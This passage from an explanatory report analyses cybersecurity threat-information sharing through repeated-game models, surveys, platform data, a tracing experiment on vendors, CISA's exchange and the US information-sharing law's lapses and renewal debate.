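| Colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful (trust) | Higher | No clear link |
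| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | Higher |
| Sharing improves one's reputation in the community | No clear link | No clear link |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Lower | Lower |

The differences in frequency are modest. A member whose expectation of social reciprocity was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale. This link is statistically significant only when the model lets the effects of reciprocity vary with trust.

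The result for social reciprocity fits the repeated-game models, but it does not show that members follow a conditional policy. Members reported whether they expected others to help them if they shared, but not what they would do if somebody withheld. The expectation may also result from sharing, if members who share a lot receive more help. Both measures of sharing are members' own estimates, which nobody compared with the message board. Mermoud and colleagues accept that a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes, and recommend studying pairs of members over time.

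The survey's trust score covers only whether colleagues' knowledge is reliable, effective and useful. The researchers dropped a statement about whether colleagues would take advantage of shared knowledge because it did not fit statistically with the rest. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the fear of misuse that nearly all of Reittinger and colleagues' interviewees raised. The reputation questions came from research on public online communities, so they may be poorly suited to a closed group that exchanges classified information.

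The two versions agree on social reciprocity, trust and reputation, but they describe the main obstacle differently. In the working paper it is "institutional barriers", which have a strong negative effect, and Mermoud and colleagues conclude that ISACs need better rules and organisation. In the journal version it is "executional cost", measured by four statements about lack of time, effort and laborious procedures. This is strongly linked with intensity and less strongly with frequency, the reverse of the working paper's pattern. A manager who agrees that sharing takes too long might blame the ISAC's rules, poor software or a small team, and the journal version leaves the cause to later research.

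The link with pay and job security is a reminder that individual managers decide whether their firms post a warning. A firm's discount factor δ may be high enough to sustain sharing even when its security manager expects to change jobs within a year. Longer-standing MELANI members did not share significantly more once the models controlled for their other answers. This is weak evidence about patience, because the survey did not reach members who had left.

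### A few contributors supply most of the information

Platform records show what members did without relying on their memory. In *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022) analysed the full history of a MISP platform run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. By 8 February 2022, the platform had 1,908 member organisations and 39,639 *events*, entries that each describe one threat and its indicators.

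Ten organisations contributed two-thirds of these events, an average of about 2,600 each. Another 475 contributed the rest, an average of about 28 each. The remaining 1,423, three-quarters of all members, contributed nothing to the wider community.

The number of people an organisation has on the platform does not explain these differences. The second-largest contributor had two user accounts and 5,637 events, while another organisation had 56 accounts and 1,060 events. Some of the largest contributors probably upload events automatically, so event counts may reflect an organisation's software more than its willingness to share.

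Gillard and colleagues could not see what members shared privately in smaller groups, so a bank that sends every breach report to five trusted partners counts as having contributed nothing. Dates are also unreliable, because an organisation may run its own MISP server for years, then join the community and upload its old events at once with their original dates. If one member's events are dated later than another's, the first member was not necessarily responding to the second.

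Contributions are just as unequal on ThreatFox, a free platform for indicators run by the Swiss project abuse.ch. In *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), Jollès, Gillard and colleagues studied 767,396 indicators published there up to July 2022 by 106 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. About 10 per cent of users supplied about 98 per cent of the indicators.

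Free-riding very likely occurs on ThreatFox, as Jollès and colleagues conclude, but their figures are not good evidence for it. Anyone can download the indicators without an account, so the data cannot show how many people use the platform without contributing. Among contributors, one person may share ten indicators and another ten thousand because that is all each of them has.

Firms contribute to ThreatFox even though those that withhold indicators can still download everything, so the threat of losing access cannot be what makes them share. In the stage game, contributors must therefore gain a benefit B from their own sharing that exceeds its cost L. L is low because a program can submit indicators automatically. The benefits may include recognition, since the platform awards symbolic credits and lists the "richest" contributors. Many early contributors also knew each other already from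 abuse.ch's older projects.

Users can ask for indicators of a particular threat, and contributors earn more credits for supplying them. Of 105 such requests, 62 received at least one response. Contributors shared 80 per cent of the domain names for Formbook, a family of malware, while a request was open. Jollès and colleagues point out that an attack in progress could have caused both the request and the sharing, just as a busy month leads both of the two banks to report more.

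### Following planted information

Neither platform's records show what members kept to themselves. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, solved this problem by writing harmless programs that imitate malware and planting a different one with each of 30 security vendors. The vendors included antivirus companies, platforms that collect threat information, and services that analyse suspicious files in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where malware can run without doing damage.

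The method works like putting a serial number on a banknote:

1. When a vendor runs its program, the program contacts a web address that is unique to that run. The address leads to a server the researchers control, and it encodes which vendor received the program and some features of the machine that ran it.
2. The program also leaves a copy of itself on the machine. If somebody runs the copy, it contacts a new address that contains the history of the earlier runs.
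3. If a different company later runs the program or the copy, somebody has passed on the file. If the company only looks up the address, somebody has passed on the address.

About two-thirds of the vendors analysed the program, usually within half an hour, but only 17 per cent shared what they extracted. Each vendor that shared did not share more than half of its indicators. Programs traced to one antivirus company ran 213 times, each time with a new address, but only 16 of these addresses appeared on one large platform and 12 on another.

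Vendors were also selective about what they shared, passing on domain names much more often than the files themselves. Six vendors, some from outside the original 30, shared domain names with the large platforms. Galloway and colleagues write that four of these also shared full web addresses, although their results table lists such addresses for only two.

Some vendors shared late. One antivirus company appears to have waited about two days before sending its file to a large platform. Galloway and colleagues note that a delay can give a vendor exclusive use of the information, which is valuable to a company that sells it.

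Much of the sharing went in one direction. One antivirus company ran files that originated with six other vendors but shared none of its own. If the other vendors had been playing tit-for-tat, they would have stopped sharing with it. But the large platforms sell access to their data as well as giving some away, so this company may pay for what it receives instead of sharing in return.

These vendors are not members of an ISAC, and most had never agreed to share what they found. The researchers could also have missed information shared through private channels if nobody ran the file or looked up the address. Some vendors may have thought the program too unimportant to pass on, although an average of 27.5 detection engines on the scanning service VirusTotal classified such files as malicious. The experiment shows that companies with information to share often withhold it, but not how they would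 respond to a partner that withheld information from them.

An ISAC could adapt the method to improve its detection rate. With members' consent, it could occasionally send each of them harmless test attacks and see who reports them. Suppose a member that shares everything notices and reports a test 80 per cent of the time. It would fail to report all three of three independent tests less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas a member that always withholds would never report any. Treating three unreported tests as a sign of withholding would therefore give a false-alarm rate far below the running example's 10 per cent. But a member could learn to recognise the tests and report only those, and every test takes up staff time, which members are already short of.

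### The US government's automated exchange

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Participants include federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and ISACs. The system passes indicators from machine to machine in real time and removes the name of the organisation that supplied them. It should therefore reduce two of the main obstacles to sharing, the staff time it takes and the damage it can do to an organisation's reputation.

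The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, audits the programme every two years. The latest audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
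| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the number of indicators shared depended mostly on one or two contributors. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, because of security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The number recovered in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform joined that March and passed on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the federal one. The other contributors together supplied about 1.5 million indicators, not much more than the total for 2023.

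Some participants probably left because they found that the information was not worth the work of receiving and filtering it. CISA officials told the auditors that many security products still did not fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, which makes it harder for participants to load the indicators into their defences. Free-riding does not explain the departures, because a free-rider would gain nothing by leaving a service that costs nothing and does not require it to share.

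The auditors mainly blame CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended that CISA hire staff for training and outreach and get participants to share more, and DHS OIG (2022) again recommended hiring staff. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that, by the 2024 audit, use of the service had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Better outreach might well have helped, but the auditors did not compare it with other remedies.

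In September 2025, CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plans to close the exchange and promised to evaluate its costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. The service cost about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024, although some participants are ISACs that can pass the information on to many members.

### Why so many members contribute little

None of these studies proves that members free-ride. The MISP records show only that most members contributed nothing to the whole community. Galloway and colleagues come closest, because they knew what each vendor had and saw that some vendors who withheld files used files from others, though any vendor that paid for access was a customer rather than a free-rider.

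We should also expect unequal contributions if firms differ in what they find. Suppose ten organisations with large sensor networks detect 2,600 threats each, 475 others detect 28 each, and the rest detect nothing new. If all of them shared everything, their contributions would look almost exactly like those on the Luxembourg platform. Some federal bodies told CISA that they could not produce unique indicators of value to others, which supports this explanation. But it cannot explain the behaviour of the vendors that Galloway and colleagues studied, because each had received a unique program.

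Lack of staff is the explanation for low sharing with the most consistent support. In the Swiss survey, time and effort were the only factor associated with less sharing on both measures. CISA officials also reported that some federal bodies did not want to spend resources on preparing information for outsiders. But these accounts come from people who may find it easier to say they are busy than to say they would rather not share. When DHS OIG asked 135 participants in the federal exchange for their views, only ten replied, none of them federal.

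Lack of staff overlaps with free-riding, because staff time is part of L, but the remedy is different. If staff time accounts for 3 of the 4 units of L in the running example, automating the work would lower L to 1. The δ required for grim trigger would then fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and the money transfer required under imperfect monitoring would fall from 5.7 to 1.4. An ISAC may therefore achieve more by helping members prepare reports than by trying to catch those that withhold them.

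Legal caution should mainly affect information about people and breaches, and make firms prefer small groups. There are signs of both effects. ThreatFox accepts only information that anyone may read, so contributors must first remove personal data. MELANI's members can choose whether to send a report to its staff, to selected peers or to everybody. Some federal bodies share only with other federal bodies, and others have policies that restrict sharing to their own sector.

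But legal caution does not seem to prevent sharing altogether. Swiss banks face secrecy laws and restrictions on sending client data abroad, yet Mermoud and colleagues describe finance as the sector most engaged in sharing, although the survey found no significant difference between sectors. The programs that Galloway and colleagues planted contained no client data, so vendors had little reason under privacy law to withhold them.

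Ordinary members probably contribute little more because they have little new to report and too few staff to report it than because they have decided to free-ride. Commercial advantage better explains why security vendors hold back, since they earn money from information that others lack. An ISAC could test the explanation for ordinary members by automating reporting for a randomly chosen half of its silent members. If these members began to contribute useful information, they had something to report and the effort of reporting it was stopping them. If they switched the software off but kept reading other members' reports, free-riding would be the more likely explanation.

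## How much shared threat information is worth to those who receive it

The models assume that a firm knows how much it gains from its partner's reports, G, and that G is larger than what it loses by sharing its own, L. The running example sets G at 10. To measure G directly, researchers would have to compare a firm's losses from attacks with what it would have lost without the reports. They usually measure something easier, such as whether the information was new to the recipient, timely and correct.

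### Phishing sites that companies did not tell each other about

The closest evidence to a direct measurement comes from companies that banks hire to get phishing websites taken down. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, analysed six months of lists of phishing sites, including lists from two of these companies. The two companies shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other. As a result, company A often knew about a site imitating one of company B's client banks, while B did not know about the site and took no action.

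*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, reports that a phishing site stayed up about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of it, and two days longer on average if the company learned of it late. Using a model they call "rough and ready", the researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only two companies' lists. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says that the company with the contract did not know about more than a third of the pages imitating its banks.

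Five days may overstate the effect, because the sites that a company misses may also be harder to remove. The banks and their customers get most of the gain, while a takedown company that gives its list to a rival loses a selling point. Moore and Clayton suggested that the banks, which pay for the takedowns, could insist on sharing. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a takedown company, replied that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give away data that was expensive to collect.

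In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore proposes a club in which companies that receive more than they contribute pay a finder's fee. For example, 500 sites might imitate company A's bank, with A finding 400 and company B finding the other 100. Another 500 might imitate B's bank, with B finding 300 and A finding the other 200. If they share, A learns of 100 more sites imitating its bank and B learns of 200, so B pays A for the difference.

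This example also shows that G can differ between partners. If each extra site is worth 0.05 to the company responsible for it, G is 5 for A and 10 for B. With L = 4, A needs a δ of at least 0.8 to share under grim trigger, while B needs only 0.4. A has less reason to share, although it is better at finding sites and its list is worth more. If B paid A a fee of 2.5, each company would be left with 3.5 when both share.

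### Little overlap between sources

Other kinds of threat information have similar gaps. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading commercial providers that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.8 per cent of the internet addresses for these groups, 4.0 per cent of the domain names and 2.5 per cent of the file hashes appeared in both feeds. When both providers listed an indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first, although this figure is based on only 44 cases.

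Free sources overlap just as little. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected STIX records from ten public sources and found that only about 4 per cent duplicated a record from another source. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) checked the domain names that real users looked up against three free blocklists, and two of the lists had no matches in common. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that extracts indicators from social media. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the indicators the system found. Of the 1,126 indicators that did also appear in a feed, however, the system found only 18.7 per cent first.

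Low overlap suggests that each new contributor adds a lot. Suppose every firm independently discovers 4 per cent of all malicious addresses. Two firms' lists will then overlap by 4 per cent, and each further firm adds 96 per cent as many new addresses as the one before. Ten firms together know about a third of the addresses, and fifty know 87 per cent. Real sources specialise in different places and methods, so they are not independent and may overlap less than their coverage would suggest.

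### Many addresses, few attacks

An attacker can use hundreds of addresses in one campaign, so two feeds can list entirely different addresses and still warn of the same attack. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) counts attacks instead of addresses. It checks which kinds of public source had published something linked to each of 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Research by security vendors covered 77.8 per cent of the attacks. Adding a second kind of source raised this to 92.6 per cent, a gain about a fifth as large as the first kind's coverage. A third raised it to 96.3 per cent.

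The gains probably level off more slowly than these figures suggest. Each kind of source combines many organisations, and a single vendor would cover fewer attacks than all vendors together. The researchers also included only attacks for which at least one public source had published a linked signal by the day of the attack, and they counted later reports when measuring coverage.

The two rates give very different results for a group of fifty firms. In the table below, the first report is worth 10 and L is 4. For comparison, it also includes the 80 per cent rate used earlier.

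| What each further firm adds, compared with the one before | Gain to a firm if the other 49 share | δ needed for grim trigger | What the fiftieth firm to share adds for the others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (overlap of addresses) | 216 | 0.02 | 69 |
| 80% (earlier example) | 50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 19% (coverage of attacks) | 12 | 0.32 | Almost nothing |

Even a fiftieth contributor is well worth having if members want a complete list of addresses to block, but a few good contributors may be enough if they mainly want to know that an attack is under way.

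### A free blocklist from 4,000 volunteers

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition on Slack in March 2020 to track criminals who were exploiting the pandemic. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months. Members pooled their information, and anyone could download the coalition's list of malicious domains without contributing. For *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) downloaded the list repeatedly until July 2020 and compared it with other defences.

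The coalition mostly collected information that security companies already had. Its volunteers could not check every submission by hand, so it automated the work with VirusTotal, which combines the results of 84 domain scanners. The coalition added a domain to its list if at least ten scanners flagged it as malicious, and dropped it if fewer than four did. Only 5.14 per cent of the domains that users submitted through the coalition's main sharing group reached the list, and they made up 1.23 per cent of it.

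This check kept false alarms low but also removed much of the most valuable information, because many firms are already protected from a domain that ten scanners recognise. The list also became less focused on the pandemic. In the early weeks, up to 73 per cent of its domains had pandemic-related names, but after the coalition switched to automatic checks, the proportion stayed below 4 per cent. More domains contained "whatsapp" than all the pandemic-related words combined.

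A lower threshold would have admitted far more domains. In a large record of internet lookups, Bouwman and colleagues found 610 pandemic-related domains that at least ten scanners had flagged, and 5,767 that between four and ten had flagged. Some of the 5,767 were probably harmless. But suppose a firm gains 1 from blocking a malicious domain and loses 3 from blocking an honest business. The firm then benefits from blocking any group of domains of which more than three-quarters are malicious, so requiring near-certainty wastes useful warnings.

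To judge how much the list added, the researchers checked whether domain registration companies, which can disable domains, or Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of the main web browsers, had acted against each domain before it was listed. At least one of them had already acted against 58.4 per cent of all the domains on the list, but only 25.1 per cent of the pandemic-related ones.

These percentages give a rough idea of how G might change in the running example. Suppose that a partner's information is worth 10 if it is all new, and that domains somebody has already acted against are worth nothing.

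| | Domains not yet acted against | G | δ needed if L = 4 | δ needed if L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 41.6% | 4.2 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Pandemic-related domains | 74.9% | 7.5 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

With L = 4, only extremely patient firms would share information like that on the list as a whole. Automated sharing, with L = 0.1, would still be easy to sustain. The true values of G may be lower, because a firm's own security software may be one of the scanners that had flagged a domain. But the list clearly helped some defenders. When Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains, began using the list in May 2020, the share of listed domains it blocked rose from as little as 30 per cent to nearly all.

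The difference between the rows suggests that a sharing group is most useful when it focuses on threats that general defences miss. For an ISAC, these might be attacks on software that only its sector uses.

### Information that is late, wrong or hard to use

Jin and colleagues tested the public STIX records for several other problems. They collected about 10.4 million records from October 2014 to April 2023, of which 6.4 million were unique. Most of the duplicates came from sources that published the same record more than once, and a program can easily remove these. Together, the sources published about 2,000 unique records a day on average, whereas one testing institute registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily.

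The delay depended on the type of information. The sources published 72 per cent of malicious web addresses by the day someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, which is fast enough to help with many phishing campaigns. File hashes usually came much later. Only two sources listed the first sample of the WannaCry ransomware, 96 and 109 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal. They listed later variants sooner, after 30 and 50 days on average, but more than half of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

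Some records were also wrong. In 19 per cent of the entries for attackers, the name was that of a piece of malware or a technique. In a more recent sample, 97 per cent of the web addresses were confirmed as malicious by at least one VirusTotal scanner, but only 51 per cent of the IP addresses and 40 per cent of the domain names were. The unconfirmed ones may be harmless or new threats, and a recipient cannot tell which without investigating.

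Collections of detection rules, which security software uses to recognise malware, largely copy one another, whereas indicator feeds overlap little because each source makes its own discoveries. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined more than 8.4 million copies of rules in the widely used YARA format and found that 89 per cent were duplicates, so a firm that subscribes to a second collection may gain almost nothing. The median delay between somebody writing a rule and another collection adopting it was 4.2 years.

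Bad information can be worse than none, because someone has to sort through it. Suppose 60 per cent of a partner's information is useful and that part is worth 6, but sorting all of it takes staff time worth 3. G is then 3, which is less than the L of 4, so both firms are better off withholding.

A firm can also stop reading what its partner sends, which reduces G to zero. This removes the incentive that all the repeated-game policies depend on, because a firm that ignores its partner's reports loses nothing when they stop. An ISAC that removes outdated and incorrect items may therefore encourage more sharing than one that punishes withholding. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which only 52 per cent of respondents were satisfied with how timely their threat information was, and 46 per cent were unhappy that expired indicators were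 not removed.

### What buyers pay for, and what they do not know

Another way to estimate G is to look at what threat intelligence providers charge. In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues found that leading providers charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. A customer of one provider they studied might have received 2,500 indicators and 100 written reports a month in 2018. At an assumed price of $300,000 a year, that is $10 per indicator if all the value is in the indicators, or $250 per report if it is all in the reports.

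A bank's head of threat intelligence said that a team of six or seven people cost €1 million to €1.5 million a year, including tools. That is roughly €110 per hour of one person's work, so a report that takes two hours costs about as much to write as a single buyer pays for it. On these figures, G is close to L for a pair of firms, even before counting the risk of a leak. If nine other firms read the report, it is worth far more to them together than it costs to write.

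Prices are a poor guide to value if buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Researchers interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat information and found that most judged it informally. One manager described the evaluation method as "Just a feeling of the analysts". Another had negotiated a price down by a factor of ten. Few worried about how many attacks a feed missed, perhaps because a missed attack is harder to notice than a false alarm.

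They worried more about their analysts' time. One said that a commercial source had "negative value" because its false alarms took so long to investigate. Another filtered out emails from a trusted community and tended to ignore them because there were so many, but would probably read emails from a source that sent only two a year. More sharing can therefore lower the value of each report, even when every report is accurate.

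A firm also has to decide whether to join a sharing group before it knows what the other members have. *Compare Before You Buy* describes a way for a firm to query a provider's database before paying for it, while keeping the data private. The method is meant for buyers who might otherwise pay twice for the same indicators, but two banks could use something similar to estimate G before they agree to share.

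### Indicators and detailed accounts of incidents

Most of these measurements concern raw indicators, which are the easiest information to count and share. More than 90 per cent of the STIX records that Jin and colleagues collected were indicators. In the older version of the format, only 0.09 per cent of these came with a rule for detecting the attack. In the newer version, according to their conference slides, 98 per cent described the method of attack only in ordinary prose, which a person has to read before the firm can act on it.

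Detailed accounts appear to be worth more to firms with people to read them. All 14 of the professionals that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed valued context, which helps them understand an alert and explain it to others. One survey that Jin and colleagues cite found that many organisations valued information about attackers and their methods more than simple indicators, but a 2019 survey that Bouwman and colleagues cite found the reverse. Most respondents to the 2019 survey were analysts who deal with alerts all day, so they may have had more use for indicators.

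Accounts of attackers' methods can also give more warning. In the study by Emeksiz and colleagues, vendor research published on or before the day of an attack appeared a median of 24 days before it. For malware samples on VirusTotal, the median was zero days. For comparison, the study also included 12 serious vulnerabilities and warnings that had not led to a publicly reported attack within 180 days. Vendors wrote about four of these, so a firm that reacted to every vendor report would do some unnecessary work.

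Firms in the same sector may share threat information faster than vendors but less thoroughly. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company said the company quite often heard things earlier from others in its sector than from its paid vendors. An analyst at a bank said a colleague at another bank would probably send only a few indicators or a short write-up, for lack of time.

The extra cost of a detailed account matters less if its value rises in proportion. If an account costs 8 to share, it must be worth more than 8 to the recipient for sharing to benefit both firms, and 20 for the required δ to fall to 0.4, as in the running example. None of the studies measures this value, and it surely varies between recipients. A bank with seven analysts might gain 20 from an account of a rival's breach. A small firm with no security staff might gain nothing from the same account, but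 might gain 2 from a list of addresses that its firewall can load automatically.

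## Legal protection and compulsory reporting

A law can change the payoffs of the sharing game by protecting firms from lawsuits over what they share, which lowers L, or by fining firms that withhold information. If the protection may soon expire, firms can rely less on future exchanges, which lowers δ.

Suppose half of the L of 4 in the running example is legal risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of a claim that costs the firm 200. A complete liability shield then lowers L to 2, and the δ that grim trigger requires falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the firm must spend staff time worth 0.5 removing personal data to qualify, the required δ is 0.25. A firm with the shield still saves 2 by withholding in a single exchange, so the dilemma remains. The shield also does not reduce the ordinary time and effort of sharing, which was associated with less sharing in the Swiss survey.

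A fine works like a benefit from the firm's own sharing. If withholding costs a firm f in fines on average, it saves only L − f by withholding, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (L − f) / G.

With L = 4, an expected fine of 2 also lowers the required δ to 0.20. If the expected fine f is above 4, a firm shares even in a single exchange or in the last month before a merger. But if the government catches only one withholding firm in ten, it must charge each firm it catches more than 40 to bring the expected fine above 4.

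Legal uncertainty threatens the sharing of the most sensitive information first. Suppose two banks with a δ of 0.9 would end their exchange for good if they lost the legal shield. A 20 per cent chance of losing it in each period lowers δ to 0.72, which is still far above the 0.40 they need for ordinary sharing. For a breach report that costs 8 to share, however, they need a δ of 0.80, and a chance of just over 11 per cent is enough to stop them from sharing it.

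### What the US law of 2015 protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows American companies to share information about threats and defences with each other and with the federal government, and protects them from liability when they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must remove personal information before sharing.

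The Act also protects companies from antitrust liability, which matters in an ISAC whose members compete with each other. It exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws, so a journalist or rival cannot obtain a firm's report through a public-records request. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a company that shares information does not give up legal privilege, the confidentiality of its dealings with its lawyers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists limits on how regulators may use the information.

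These protections lower only the legal part of L. Another member can still leak a report, and customers can still leave after reading about it.

### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years. Since that term ended, it has kept the Act alive through temporary extensions attached to government funding bills:

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under the original term |
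| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under the third extension |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) cites official guidance for the dates of the lapses. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) describes the same two lapses. There have been only two, because Congress passed the third extension before the second ran out, although Matishak (2026) writes in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Act has lapsed "a handful of times". Matishak also reports that on 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government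 until 19 March and extend the Act again.

Congress may renew the Act or restore it soon after a lapse, so its expiry date is not a known last period of the game.

### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

Forecasts before and during the first lapse included expert warnings, reported by The Cipher Brief, that sharing between companies and the federal government could fall by as much as 80 per cent without the Act.

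Nobody appears to have published figures that show whether sharing fell, so the best evidence is what a few well-placed people said. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen wanted Congress to renew the Act for ten years, so a fall would have helped his case. But he credited the steady sharing to his agency's reputation, which gave him a reason to play down any decline.

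Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Data Protection Report (2025) reports that sharing continued during the first lapse, although companies had to reassess their legal risks.

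The running example suggests why existing partners might keep sharing during a lapse in the Act while newcomers hesitate. Suppose L rises from 4 to 8 during the lapse and firms expect Congress to restore the Act by the next period. At δ = 0.9, a bank that goes on sharing with its partner loses 8 now but keeps future exchanges worth 54. It needs a δ of at least 0.57 to continue, compared with 0.80 if L stayed at 8 permanently. A newcomer does not know whether its partner will reciprocate. To start sharing during the lapse, it must believe there is at least a 15 per cent chance that its partner will, compared with 7 per cent in normal times. If it expects the lapse to be permanent, the threshold rises to 44 per cent.

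The forecast of an 80 per cent fall could therefore be wrong for a six-week lapse but roughly right for permanent repeal. The government kept the federal exchange of automated indicators running during the lapse, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported it would. The exchange's figures for those weeks are not public, but even if they were, they would not show whether the forecast was right, because the total depends largely on one or two contributors.

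### The campaign for renewal to 2035

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and groups from aviation and telecommunications, asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years as part of the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill extends the Act through 2035, but the Senate version does not.

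The groups argued that renewal had become more urgent because advanced AI systems can find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Defenders therefore have to share information faster, and the groups said that how fast they can share it depends on the legal certainty the Act provides.

Legal protection can affect G as well as L, because a firm that can skip legal review can send a report before it loses value. This benefit grows as attacks speed up. Suppose a report is worth 10 if a firm sends it immediately and loses half its value every 24 hours. After a 12-hour legal review it is worth about 7, and the δ required rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If attackers move so fast that the value halves every six hours, the same review leaves the report worth 2.5, which is less than the 4 it costs to share.

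It is a good argument for keeping the Act in force, but a weaker one for renewing it unchanged for ten years. The Act predates generative AI and does not specifically mention AI. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. A longer term gives firms more certainty but removes the deadline that might make Congress update the definitions.

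Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act for a reason unrelated to threat sharing. He wants Congress to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he accuses the agency CISA of having done. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, also called CISA. The Trump administration supports renewal without conditions. Paul's objection may soon matter less, because Democrats will take control of the Senate in 2027 and Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to lead the committee.

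### Laws that require firms to report

The US government still relies mainly on voluntary sharing. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House told regulators on 7 December 2026 to find ways to encourage more voluntary sharing. The government is also preparing to make some reports compulsory.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties are not yet in force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. In the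 EU, the NIS2 Directive already requires organisations in important sectors to warn a national authority of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late.

### Audits and sanctions

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built a model of such laws, prompted by the proposal for the EU's first NIS directive. It works as follows:

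1. Two firms each decide how much to spend on security. A breach at one may spread to the other.
2. A firm notices 80 per cent of its own breaches. It then decides whether to report them to an authority, which costs it q in paperwork and bad publicity.
3. The authority uses the report to advise the other firm, which makes breaches less likely to spread.
4. The authority audits a proportion a of the firms that have reported nothing. An audit finds every breach, and a firm with an unreported one pays a sanction S as well as the disclosure cost q.

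A report helps only the other firm, so without audits neither firm reports, just as neither shares in the stage game. With audits, a firm that has noticed a breach pays q if it reports and a(q + S) on average if it does not. It reports if

a ≥ q / (q + S).

If q is 4, the same as L in the running example, and the sanction is also 4, the authority must audit half of the silent firms. A sanction of 36 lowers the share to one in ten. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. Auditing half of them would take 40,000 audits in each period.

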